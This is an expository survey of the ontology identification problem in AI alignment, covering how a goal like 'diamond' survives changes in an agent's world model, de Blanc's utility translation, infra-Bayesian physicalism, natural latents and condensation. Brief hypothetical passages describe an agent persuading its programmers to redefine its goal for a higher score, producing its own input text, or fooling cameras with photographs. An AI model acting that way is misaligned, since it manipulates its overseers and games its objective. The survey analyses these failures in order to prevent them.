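Even if designers can read the AI's world model, they still have to attach the goal to the right category in it. They might trace the causes of pictures of diamonds, though this is ambiguous, or search the model for something that fits a structural description. Arbital suggests looking for things made of six smaller things X, near six Y and six Z, with each thing bound by shared Xs to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. X, Y and Z are electrons, protons and neutrons, but the description doesn't name them.

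Description matching lets the agent repeat the search whenever its model changes, even if diamond has moved from category 803,844 to elsewhere. But the designers have to guess correctly how the model will represent carbon. If the model treats diamonds as hard, clear solids and doesn't represent their parts, nothing in it will match this description. A very detailed model might contain several matches, for instance if it includes a computer simulating a crystal atom by atom. The description also has to get the borderline cases right, and this one excludes carbon with extra neutrons.

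Programmers could instead inspect the model and point to the category themselves. They might have to repeat this after every change of ontology, which is practical only if they can keep up. Arbital suggests they might keep up with a system that carries out one order at a time and runs on known algorithms, especially if most updates leave some levels of the model unchanged or include an explicit mapping between the old model and the new one. It therefore lists ontology identification among the problems that designers are more likely to avoid in practice.

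These methods may disagree, or one method may find several candidates. Arbital says the agent should then ask the programmers rather than maximise a weighted average of the candidates. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that "diamond" means one category and 30% sure that it means another, and with the same resources it can make 1 unit of the first or 10 of the second. The weighted average scores these options 0.7 and 3, so the agent would make only the second kind, although it thinks this is probably the wrong one.

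### Locating the programmers

To ask the programmers what "diamond" means, the agent has to know what a programmer is. If its goal defines programmers as beings made of carbon atoms, and its new world model contains only quantum fields, it may lose track of them, and it can't ask them what "programmer" means until it has found them.

The meaning of a question and its answer stays fixed when the model changes if both are defined by sense data, such as the text that arrives from a particular keyboard. But this is a sensory goal concept, so the agent could satisfy it by producing the text itself. A broader definition that still works when someone replaces the keyboard has to refer to people in the world, which brings back the problem of finding that category in a changing model. Arbital doesn't resolve this, but advises designers to record the dependency whichever option they choose.

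The regress is less damaging than it may seem, because if the AI can ask its programmers, only the term "programmers" has to survive a change of ontology, rather than every term in the goal. Programmers also have an unusual causal role. According to Arbital, a search for the agents that caused the AI's own code might plausibly find them. An agent may well relearn what a programmer is under new physics, as the commenter on Arbital's page expected, but it is less clear that its goal would then refer to programmers. AIXI-atomic also has accurate expectations about its experiments and still aims at the wrong thing.

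Even an agent that can find its programmers may have a reason to influence their answer. If diamond is expensive and glass is cheap, the agent could score higher by persuading them to answer "glass". Arbital's research agenda therefore calls for a proof that the agent will have no incentive to change what its goal refers to. The agent would have to treat the category's boundaries as a fact about the past that it cannot alter.

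### Models with several levels

A practical agent would not simulate every atom. In Arbital's example, an engineer thinks of an aeroplane in terms of wings when studying its flight and in terms of atoms when studying the chemistry of its materials. Arbital calls such a model a multi-level map. It found no formal account of how to reason with probabilities over these maps, even for an agent with unlimited computing power, and describes this as a major gap.

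A diamond maximizer's goal counts bonds between carbon atoms, but it plans a factory in terms of machines, fuel and tonnes of graphite. To compare two factories, it has to relate tonnes of output to numbers of bonds without working out the position of each atom. It also has to preserve this relation when it finds a better way to represent the factory.

Arbital suggests starting with a two-level model of a very simple system, such as a half adder, the circuit that adds two binary digits. One level could describe the digits and the other the electronics. The agent should be able to leave the lower level partly blank and handle uncertainty at both levels. It should also have a prior over many such models, because a single handmade one would not show how to learn them. Even this would be major progress.

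Arbital also sketches a series of toy problems for readable models in general:

1. An agent learns a causal model of its environment. Its goal concerns something at a distance from its senses, such as the cause of the cause of its input, and a program has to find that thing in the learned model.
2. New information changes the model, and the agent has to adjust what it pursues without a break.
3. The environment is complicated enough for the details of learning to affect how the model represents the relevant object, and the agent has to act sensibly while unsure which representation is right.

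### Translating a utility function between two models

Another approach is to leave the new model unlabelled and work out how its states correspond to the old model's states. De Blanc did this for finite state models, which have a limited number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state.

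Call the old model $O_0$ and the new one $O_1$. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ lists the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix $A$ lists the probability of each observation in each state. The utility function $U_0$ covers only old states. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each new state $s$ into a probability distribution over old states $t$, and defines the new utility as the average

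$$U_1(s)=\sum_t \phi(t\mid s)\,U_0(t).$$

The map should depend only on the structure of the models and not on the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from the names, it should match each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical it should come close to doing so. To measure closeness, de Blanc adds a map $\psi$ from old states to new ones. (He writes it as $\phi^{-1}$, although it need not be a true inverse.) He borrows the idea of *bisimulation* from computer science, in which each of two models can simulate the other. To predict what action $x$ does in the new model, the agent can translate its present state into the old model, apply the old model's prediction, and translate the result back. The same should work in the other direction, and the two models should agree about observations:

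$$T_1^x\approx\psi\,T_0^x\,\phi,\qquad T_0^x\approx\phi\,T_1^x\,\psi,\qquad A_1\approx A_0\,\phi,\qquad A_0\approx A_1\,\psi.$$

The measure of error is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For a true distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$ it is $\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero if they match. If one outcome is certain, it equals $\log(1/q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the approximation gives to that outcome. Writing $D$ for the sum of these divergences over the columns of a matrix, the procedure chooses $\phi$ and $\psi$ to minimise

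$$\sum_x\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi).$$

The last two terms follow the condition de Blanc states in words. His printed formula has an extra factor in each, which gives the matrices the wrong dimensions to multiply.

### The corridor

De Blanc tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it walks into a wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

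A program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It found several local optima, and the best result of ten runs was this:

| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The translated utility is 1 at the right end of the five-cell corridor and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

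The middle cell splits almost evenly because any other split predicts movement less well. Let $p$ be the probability that $\phi$ translates new cell 3 as old cell 2, with $1-p$ for old cell 3. A step right from new cell 3 should lead to new cell 4. The old model gets this right only if the agent starts from old cell 2 and moves to old cell 3, which $\psi$ translates as new cell 4 with probability 0.715. The correct outcome therefore has probability $0.715p$. By the same reasoning, a step left has the correct outcome with probability $0.715(1-p)$. The combined penalty for the two steps is

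$$\log\frac{1}{0.715\,p}+\log\frac{1}{0.715\,(1-p)},$$

which is smallest at $p=\tfrac12$ and infinite if $p$ is 0 or 1.

De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true at the ends, but the middle cell returns to itself with probability only 0.276. The agent's goal is also easy to translate, because the agent can see when it is at the right end. If its goal had been to stand in old cell 3, the translated utility would have been 1 in new cell 4 and about one half in the middle cell, and it is hard to say whether that is correct.

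### What the translation leaves undecided

De Blanc acknowledged that his method covers only finite models and is too slow for large ones. It also doesn't handle continuous models, a change of sensors or motors, or models whose time steps differ in length. He questioned the sharp distinction between being unsure which model is right and being unsure which state the world is in. An agent could instead have a single large model with utilities for only some states, and would then need a way to extend those utilities to the rest.

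Translation can also make a goal too coarse. Suppose an agent wants to be as far right as possible, and each cell of its corridor turns out to contain ten smaller ones. If $\phi$ assigns all ten to the old cell, the agent is indifferent between them. De Blanc's map is probabilistic, so it can instead give a new cell a utility between those of two old cells. For example, if a corridor modeled as four cells with utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3 turns out to have five, the new cells would have utilities 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. But the criterion doesn't guarantee such a smooth result in general.

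One could require only that the new utilities within each old cell average to that cell's old utility, and use a prior over utility functions to choose among those that qualify. The prior might favor functions that are smooth, symmetrical or simple. The designers would again have to choose a prior, because the old goal doesn't determine how to value distinctions the agent couldn't previously make.

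An agent may also have better evidence of how its old and new models correspond than the models themselves provide. Scientists who replace a theory usually learn in the process how the old quantities relate to the new ones. For example, special relativity's rule for combining velocities approximates the old rule at low speeds. An agent that recorded such relations as it learned would not have to reconstruct them from the two finished models.

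A more serious limit is that the criterion depends only on how states lead to one another and what the agent observes. In the example of the sealed vault, a map that swaps the diamonds and the perfect imitations scores the same as the correct one but would make the agent value imitations. If making diamonds looked different from making imitations, the states before the vault closed would give the correct map a better score. De Blanc's procedure can therefore preserve a goal about hidden things only where those things affect the model's predictions.

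### Valuing computations instead of objects

In Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), each hypothesis likewise has its own set of physical states, $\Phi$. Kosoy and Appel reject the obvious way to give an agent a stable goal, which is to equip every hypothesis with a map from $\Phi$ to a fixed ontology in which the designers state their values. Simulators could arrange the microscopic details of their own universe so that a very short map would translate them into a convincing imitation of ours. A hypothesis could also, with little added complexity, tie the laws of physics to events that are simple in the value ontology, for example by making a physical constant double if all paperclips are red.

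De Blanc's $\phi$ is a map of this kind, but the objection applies to it less directly. His procedure calculates the map from the two models, and a hypothesis can't supply its own. The objection would matter more in a version that had to translate to and from every program AIXI considers.

Kosoy and Appel propose that value belongs to computations rather than to physical objects. Every hypothesis can then share one ontology of programs, their outputs, and facts about which programs the universe runs. For a diamond maximizer, the relevant computations are simulations of the physics that defines "diamond". The post works out a related example in detail for the Game of Life.

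Let $\Gamma$ be the set of all possible ways of assigning outputs to programs. With two programs that each print 0 or 1, $\Gamma$ has four members: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A hypothesis is a joint belief about $\Gamma$ and $\Phi$. The *bridge transform* adds to this belief a set $\alpha$ of the assignments that the physical facts leave open. If $\alpha$ is {10, 11}, the physical facts determine that the first program prints 1 but don't determine what the second prints, so the universe is running the first program but not the second. The agent's loss function (the quantity it tries to make small) depends only on the true assignment and on $\alpha$, so it still applies when $\Phi$ changes from atoms to quantum fields.

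This doesn't work with ordinary probabilities, because nearly every program would then count as running all the time. The agent has to be uncertain about a program's output without assigning a probability to it. Infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind the proposal, represents such uncertainty with sets of distributions.

The approach appears to avoid AIXI-atomic's mistake. If a giant atomic computer were simulating our world, the simulated diamonds would still count, because the relevant computation would be running. But a data centre running the same simulation would presumably count too, and most people who asked for diamonds would not accept that. A fixed ontology of computations handles changes in the agent's physics, but the designers still have to say which computations they mean. To do that, they have to write down the physics that defines diamond, and real matter follows the chemistry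 of 1900 only approximately.

The formalism also restricts what an agent can want. Under its "monotonicity principle", running more computations can never make things worse. If an agent cares only about experiencing a red room and a green room, having both experiences must be at least as good as having one, and having neither must be the worst case. The destruction of the universe is therefore always the worst outcome. People can easily imagine worse ones, and a goal such as "fewer sick patients" seems hard to fit into the formalism. Kosoy later called this the strongest objection to the formalism and said every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

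### Different kinds of change

Most of these proposals are attempts at one general method. Rao Pärnpuu's Tartu thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, instead sorts changes of ontology into kinds. Some change the model's level of detail (its *granularity*), and others change the context in which the agent applies its categories.

| Kind of change | Example | How the agent might carry its goal over |
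|---|---|---|
| Simple reduction (granularity) | Heat turns out to be the motion of molecules | Use a "bridge law" that links a term in one theory to a term in the other |
| Multiple realizability (granularity) | Different brain states in different people are all pain | Group the lower-level states by behaviour, by other evidence or with a theory |
| Incommensurability (granularity) | Einstein's concept of mass replaces Newton's | Understand both theories, since no direct translation exists |
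| Environmental context | A language program that knew only letters meets punctuation | Test whether the wider context makes the original goal easier to achieve |
| Social context | A society changes whom it counts as a person | Learn from how people talk and behave |

In these terms, moving from "carbon atom" to "nucleus with six protons" is a simple reduction, and de Blanc's $\phi$ is a kind of probabilistic bridge law. According to the thesis, the step to quantum physics is less straightforward and probably requires a wider understanding of the theory. The thesis doesn't provide an algorithm for finding bridge laws, but it shows why a method that works for the corridor may not work for a goal like "reduce pain".

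Pärnpuu changes the corridor to illustrate context. The agent can still only move left and right, but it now sees a four-by-four grid. Its goal is still the right end, which it can reach from any row. If the top row has a fifth cell and the agent is in the second row, it can no longer reach the rightmost cell. Its own row hasn't changed, but it is unclear whether reaching the end of that row achieves its goal.

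For changes of environmental context, the thesis suggests keeping whichever model gives the higher success rate. This makes sense for the language program, whose text becomes more like human writing once it uses punctuation. But it would be a poor general rule, because an agent could reject an accurate model in which its goal is hard to meet and adopt a less accurate one in which the goal is easy. The thesis itself warns that an evaluation that has gone wrong may still produce results.

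It also reproduces Stuart Armstrong's ranking of what could happen if rebinding fails. Armstrong sees no danger in an agent that can't understand its world at all, and little danger in one whose goal has been scrambled into something it can't influence. The worst case is an agent whose new goal resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would struggle to detect the change. AIXI-atomic fits none of these descriptions, since its predictions are good and its utility function is unchanged.

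### Restricting hypotheses to what people can grasp

*A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (Q Home, 2025) returns to readable hypotheses and offers a reason to expect that a suitable language exists. It starts from the claim that people by default care only about things they could fairly easily understand or influence. The things people value can't be arbitrarily complicated, even if the laws of physics are, because people could not have come to value something they had no way to grasp.

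Q Home would rank variables by simple features of their behaviour. A green ball, for example, is easy to follow if it moves continuously, smoothly and slowly and doesn't have countless parts. The agent would first build the best world model it could from the easiest variables, then a more predictive one from slightly harder variables, and so on. This would produce a series of readable models at different levels, and the agent would treat anything beyond the last one as noise. In this ranking, diamonds as whole clouds of atoms come before individual atoms, followed by photons bouncing off a diamond and then quantum entanglements.

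But images of diamonds rank alongside diamonds themselves. The same ambiguity appears in Q Home's analogy of players hacking a video game by searching its memory for the number of lives they have left. They lose a life and discard every value that hasn't gone down, then gain one and discard every value that hasn't gone up, and repeat. They often end up with two values, one for the actual number of lives and one for the number on the screen.

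Q Home's answer is to restrict how the agent acts. If a robot's task is to pile up stones in front of cameras, hacking the cameras would require manipulating variables that are much harder to understand than those involved in moving stones, so designers could limit the robot to variables that are easier to understand. This may rule out an electronic attack, but holding a photograph in front of a lens is no harder to understand than moving a stone. Q Home suggests that the robot could notice and report when collecting real stones no longer affects what the cameras show.

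The proposal is still informal, and Q Home acknowledges that making it precise won't be trivial. It needs a measure of complexity that applies across very different classes of model, and a rule for deciding whether a cloud of atoms in one model and a hard, clear stone in another are the same diamond.

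## Natural latents: when two world models must share a category

If every capable mind formed the category "diamond", it would be much easier to match a cloud of atoms in one model with a hard, clear stone in another. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has proposed that something close to this is true of many categories. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that different kinds of minds in the same world converge on much the same categories, because some summaries of that world are far more useful than others.

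Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, explain the reasoning with the example of a mouse running from a cat. Noise soon drowns out any effect the cat's individual hairs have on the mouse, so the mouse gains nothing by tracking them. The cat's position and direction have effects the mouse can predict, and they would still matter if the mouse had a different goal.

Chan and colleagues split the hypothesis into claims that a reader could accept separately. The universality claim is that most minds draw their categories from one fairly small, discrete set, that any general-purpose mind could learn them all, and that people and machine-learning models both use them. For a spinning gear, the set would include speed and temperature but not arbitrary sums of the two. Another claim, which is mathematical, is that natural categories are functions of *redundant* information, meaning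 information that many different parts of a system carry. Any small patch of the gear is enough to determine how fast the whole gear is turning, but not the exact velocity of a single atom far from that patch.

Everyday experience offers some evidence that world models converge on the same categories. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must do nearly all the work of finding possible referents before they hear the word. But because babies have similar brains, this is weak evidence about machines. Wentworth and Lorell therefore look for conditions under which two world models are guaranteed to share a category, however different they are inside.

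### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose there are two agents, Alice and Bob, where Alice represents the designers and Bob the machine. Both predict two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which can be any two parts of the world, and they assign the same probability to every combination of values. Their explanations may differ, because each agent's model has its own *latent variables*, which are unobserved variables the agent uses to explain the observables.

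A latent variable $\Lambda$ *mediates* between $X_1$ and $X_2$ if the two are independent once the value of $\Lambda$ is known:

$$P[X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda]=P[X_1\mid\Lambda]\,P[X_2\mid\Lambda].$$

It is *redundant* if each observable alone determines its value, so that $\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. A *natural latent* has both properties.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of the gas, each containing a great many molecules. Either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk reveal almost nothing more about those in the other, because chaotic motion scrambles the details. Other facts about the gas have only one of the two properties:

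| Variable | Does it mediate? | Is it redundant? |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature | yes | yes |
| Whether the gas is hotter than 20°C | no, since the chunks still share the exact temperature | yes |
| The state of every molecule in the first chunk | yes | no, since the second chunk doesn't reveal it |

Real cases meet these conditions only approximately. The *entropy* $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$, in bits, that remains once $X$ is known, and it is zero if $X$ determines $Y$. The redundancy error $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ is an upper limit on both $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda\mid X_2)$. The mediation error $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ is an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and one in which $\Lambda$ mediates perfectly.

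### The two theorems

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that if $\Lambda$ mediates between the observables and another variable $R$ is redundant, then $\Lambda$ determines $R$.

To see why, fix the value of $\Lambda$. The observables are now independent, so the value of $R$ that Alice works out from $X_1$ is independent of the value she works out from $X_2$. But these two readings always agree, and independent readings can't always agree unless neither of them varies. If $R$ still had a 60% chance of being "hot" and a 40% chance of being "cold", the readings would disagree $2\times0.6\times0.4$, or 48%, of the time. So once $\Lambda$ is fixed, $R$ can have only one value. In the approximate case,

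$$H(R\mid\Lambda)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant variable, because it determines all the others. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they carry the same information.

Wentworth and Lorell's second theorem is that if Alice's latent is a mediator, she can guarantee that it is a function of Bob's, whatever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Naturalness is sufficient by the first theorem. It is also necessary, because Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are trivially independent once $X_1$ is known. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of $X_1$. He could equally use $X_2$, so hers would have to be a function of $X_2$ too. A latent that is a function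 of each observable is redundant, and a redundant mediator is natural.

Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, but not the reverse. Bob's latent may contain much more than Alice's, such as the state of every molecule, and still determine the temperature.

Alice and Bob can also be the same agent before and after a change of theory. If the old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and the new theory's latents explain all the interaction between those parts, then any natural latent of the old theory is a function of the new ones. We can use this theorem to tell in advance which variables will carry over to the new theory, whereas De Blanc's procedure has to search for the best map between the old model and the new one.

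### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through one example numerically. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails was more common. She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips.

The flips are independent once the bias is known, so the bias mediates perfectly and $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}=0$. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant because the first batch determines it exactly and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. The theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within $0+2\times0.058$, or about 0.12 bits. Tracking the errors for the two batches separately halves this bound.

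Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A thousand flips measure the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves significant doubt about the first batch's median only when the bias is between roughly 0.47 and 0.53. That range holds 6% of the prior probability, and within it the uncertainty is about one bit, which gives an average of about 0.06 bits.

So if Carol thinks only in terms of "mostly heads" and "mostly tails", she can recover her category almost perfectly from any model that tracks the coin's bias, but she can't work out the exact bias from her category.

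### When natural latents exist

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity computed from $X_1$ always equals some quantity computed from $X_2$, and the observables are independent given the value of that shared quantity. Two instruments meet this condition if both record the same coin toss perfectly and each adds its own unrelated noise.

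*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) shows how fragile this is. Suppose that 1% of the time the second instrument records a fresh toss instead of the shared one. The recordings still share 0.955 bits of information, but there is no longer an exact natural latent, because nothing informative can be computed from one recording that is certain to match something computed from the other. The post relates this to two older measures of what variables have in common. Peter Gács and János Körner's measure is the most information that someone could extract with certainty from either variable alone. Aaron Wyner's is the least information that a perfect mediator must contain. An exact natural latent exists only when the two measures are equal. For two bits that differ 10% of the time, the first measure is 0 bits and the second is 0.873.

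*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) measures redundancy error by how much information one observable adds about the latent once the other is known. Take a die of unknown bias and two equally long runs of rolls. The bias mediates perfectly between the runs, but the second run doubles the sample and so halves the variance of the estimate. The redundancy error is therefore half a bit, however long the runs are. For two normally distributed quantities that are almost identical, the post proves that no perfect mediator can have a redundancy error below about half a bit.

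The post concludes that observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept. This may not matter much for a goal term, because with long runs the missing half bit affects only the finer digits of a continuous quantity. A yes-or-no category such as Carol's loses very little, as long as few cases lie near the boundary.

### From a shared variable to a goal term

Designers who want a machine to make diamonds need less than a natural latent, because the first theorem requires only that "diamond" be redundant on their side and that the machine's latent mediate. A commenter on the online version of *Natural Latents* pointed out that people could then, in principle, recover the variable they care about from the machine's latent without seeing the observables. For instance, either of two chips from the same stone shows whether it is diamond. A machine whose model fully explains why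 the chips are alike must contain that information, whether its ontology consists of atoms, quantum fields or something nobody has thought of. This improves on hoping that a description written in terms of atoms will match something in the model.

The same commenter noted that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine. If no observable distinguishes diamonds from imitations, as with the sealed vault, "diamond" isn't redundant, and the theorem provides no guarantee.

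Alice and Bob also have to divide the world into the same observables. In an example from Chan and colleagues, two particles are always on the same side of some point. If the observables are the two positions, either one is enough to tell which side both particles are on. Physicists could equally describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and that description lacks the redundant information. Regions of space may be better observables than quantities that mix distant regions, because causes act locally. This argument is plausible for chips of a stone, but physicists also find the centre of mass reasonable, and no theorem yet selects the right variables.

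Even when a translation exists, nobody may be able to carry it out. Chan and colleagues give the example of a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, even though its output contains all the information in the input. A machine could likewise contain "diamond" in a form as unreadable as an encrypted file. It could also contain "diamond" only as raw data. Bob's latent may be a complete record of $X_1$, as it would be for a program that predicts the second observable directly from the first, and no part of such a model need track diamond specifically. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to do "the hard work" of finding out which words go with which latents.

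The largest gap is that the theorem does not determine which category a goal term refers to. The natural latent over two chips contains everything that can be learned from each chip alone, including the material, the temperature and perhaps the impurities. "Diamond" is only one function of this information. Another is "diamond if warm, zirconia if cold", which is also redundant because each chip reveals both its material and its temperature. The theorem therefore equally guarantees that this gerrymandered category can be translated. If the designers labelled all their stones in a warm room, the labels fit both categories.

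Different collections of things also have different natural latents. The features all dogs share are one candidate, but grey dogs with three legs share those features and two more. Twenty dogs can form about a million groups, each with its own common features. Chan and colleagues report a similar worry from Charlie Steiner, that there may be too many closely similar abstractions for the idea to help with alignment.

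One possible answer is to favour latents that are spread over more of the world. The features common to cats are found in cats everywhere, whereas a particular cat's genome is found only in that cat's cells. This is a naturalness prior over natural latents, and it favours dogs over three-legged grey dogs. But the world contains more carbon than diamond, so the same prior would favour "carbon" wherever the labels were consistent with both. The more widespread latent also isn't always the one that matters to an agent, since a mouse may care more about the cat in its own house than about cats in general.

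### Tiny mixtures

Both theorems assume that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the observables. People and machines learn from different experience, so they will agree only approximately. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, June 2024) showed that the match can fail completely when agreement is only approximate.

Their example is a channel that carries a message of a million bits. $X_1$ is the message sent and $X_2$ is the message received. Under the distribution $C$ the channel works and the two are identical. Under $N$ it is broken and they are unrelated. Alice is almost certain that it works and Bob is almost certain that it doesn't:

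$$P_{\text{Alice}}=(1-2^{-50})\,C+2^{-50}N,\qquad P_{\text{Bob}}=(1-2^{-50})\,N+2^{-50}C.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between these distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with a million-bit message. It takes that much evidence to turn one agent's view into the other's.

For Alice, the message sent is an excellent natural latent. It mediates perfectly, and the message received almost always reveals it. The redundancy error is about a million bits times $2^{-50}$, or roughly a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a latent that contains no information is just as good, because he thinks the messages have almost nothing in common. Both latents are nearly perfect, yet they differ by a million bits. A longer message and a smaller mixing weight make the mismatch more extreme.

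Several commenters on the post doubted that this was a defect. A short scientific paper can report an experiment that decides between two theories of the brain, and its readers may then divide up the brain quite differently. One commenter argued that Alice and Bob really do live in different worlds according to their beliefs, and that the experience of people and language models probably doesn't differ in this way. Another thought that a realistic agent would keep two hypotheses about the channel, each with its own latent, instead of a single latent for the mixture.

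These replies make the example less alarming, but they don't restore the theorem. Restoring it would require another measure of closeness by which people and machines are close enough, and nobody has supplied one. *Natural Latents* (2025) repeats in its discussion that it has no such robustness result for the agreement condition.

One of the repairs the post suggests is to build the latent by *resampling*, drawing each observable afresh from its distribution given the others. Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent implies about the messages. In July 2024 Wentworth and Lorell added a general bound of this kind, which they called mediocre because it gets worse as the number of observables grows.

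*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (August 2024) proves a related theorem. Suppose an agent mixes several distributions, and some latent is natural over the mixture. If the errors stay small however the agent changes the weights, the latent is natural over each distribution separately, because the agent could put all the weight on any one of them. The theorem reaches a similar conclusion but requires only that small changes in the weights leave the errors unchanged to first order. Its error bound is looser for distributions with less weight.

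The motivation was to explain what makes the redness of a marker the same property as the redness of a car. Wentworth and Lorell endorsed a commenter's example from finance. A trading firm averages several models of share prices and finds a "market factors" variable that is natural over the average. If the variable stays natural when the firm changes the weights, every model must take market factors into account. If an intern wrote one of the models to produce random prices, giving that model more weight would show that it ignores them.

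Both latents fail this test in the channel example. With equal weight on the working and broken channels, the message received leaves about half a million bits of uncertainty about the message sent, and an empty latent leaves a similar amount of agreement unexplained. An agent could therefore use robustness to recognise latents that a small update might destroy, but the test doesn't give Alice and Bob a latent in common.

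### What has met the critique of 2023

Chan and colleagues wrote before most of this work, and some of their other criticisms no longer apply. At the time, the theory relied on results such as Wentworth's "telephone theorem", which describes the information that survives an endless chain of variables. They objected that useful categories depend on information available at finite distances. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing beside it, but noise erases that information before the gear's effects reach another galaxy. They also found that several central claims had only informal proofs.

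The natural latents framework addresses both objections. *Natural Latents: The Math* describes handling approximation well as "a major piece missing previously", and the 2025 paper gives complete proofs with explicit errors for finite systems. The 2025 paper also requires the observables to determine the latent, at least approximately. According to Wentworth and Lorell's introduction to the paper, an earlier version allowed latents with randomness of their own, which gave much less satisfying guarantees.

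The criticisms about encoding and the choice of variables still apply. Chan and colleagues also pointed out that no theorem implied that minds will learn natural abstractions. The 2025 paper offers only an intuitive argument that they will. A system with limited capacity to pass information between its parts should tend to use the smallest mediator, and one with unreliable inputs should tend to track redundant information. A later reviewer of the critique added that a claim about what all minds learn needs a theory of learning, including how many examples and how much computation it takes to learn each category.

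They also complained that few experiments had been done, even though Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly empirical. One of the three later stood by the criticisms and found Wentworth's writing far more optimistic than their own view.

They also objected that the mathematics defined all the redundant information at once and didn't divide it into separate categories. Natural latents have the same limitation, as the bundle of material and temperature shows, but a rival theory addresses it directly.

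### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) also starts from observables that two agents agree on, called given variables. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski 2026) gives the readings of scientific instruments as an example. It compares the theory's central relation to a card catalogue that readers use to find which books to fetch for a particular question. The books stand for the latents, and each is filed under the set of given variables it helps to explain. A good library lets readers answer any question without fetching irrelevant pages.

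*A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains how the theory scores a model. For any set $A$ of given variables, the theory adds up the entropy of every latent that contributes to a member of $A$, counting only what each latent adds to those above it. The total can't be less than $H(X_A)$, the entropy of the variables in $A$, and any excess is a penalty. A perfect condensation has no excess for any set.

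Their example is a set of 36 points in four clusters, with the clusters arranged in two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores perfectly on the full set but very poorly on many smaller sets, because the last point depends on every other. A model with separate variables for the group centres, the cluster centres and the clusters' common shape scores well on most sets, though not perfectly, because a single point doesn't determine its cluster's exact centre.

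An example with stones shows what this adds to natural latents. Chips 1 and 2 come from one stone, and chip 3 comes from another stone from the same mine. Each stone is either diamond or zirconia, and all the mine's stones contain the same trace element, either boron or nitrogen. Each chip reveals its material and its trace element. The two stones' materials and the trace element are independent and carry one bit each. The natural latent over chips 1 and 2 combines their material with the trace element. No natural latent exists over all three chips, because the trace element is the only thing they all reveal, and it doesn't explain why chips 1 and 2 are made of the same material.

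Condensation puts these facts in separate variables. The variable for the trace element is linked to all three chips, the one for the first stone's material to chips 1 and 2, and the one for the second stone's material to chip 3. A model that kept all three facts in a single variable would need three bits to describe chip 3, which contains only two bits of information.

Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. Any natural latent yields a simple condensation, and a good condensation yields many natural latents of a weaker kind, which can be recovered from all but one of the observables. Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, says the theory claims, roughly, that there is "a right answer" about which concepts a set of data contains. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) calls the main result the objectivity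 theorem. The theorem applies to imperfect condensations, where some of the information about a concept may have leaked into neighbouring ones.

But the agreement is weaker than "objectivity" suggests. Even between perfect condensations, the theorem matches a latent with its counterpart only when each is taken together with all the latents filed under larger sets. In the example, two agents must agree about the first stone's material and the trace element taken together. One agent could store "diamond" under chips 1 and 2, while another could store "diamond with nitrogen, or zirconia with boron" there and recover the material by checking the trace element. Both models have a perfect score on every set of chips, so condensation gives no reason to prefer "diamond" to the gerrymandered category.

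## When the intended category is not the most natural one

A naturalness prior protects a goal term against gerrymandered rivals such as "diamond until 2030, then zirconia". But when a category close to the intended one is more natural, the prior favours that category instead. For example, Lewis's measure ranks "carbon" as more natural than "diamond".

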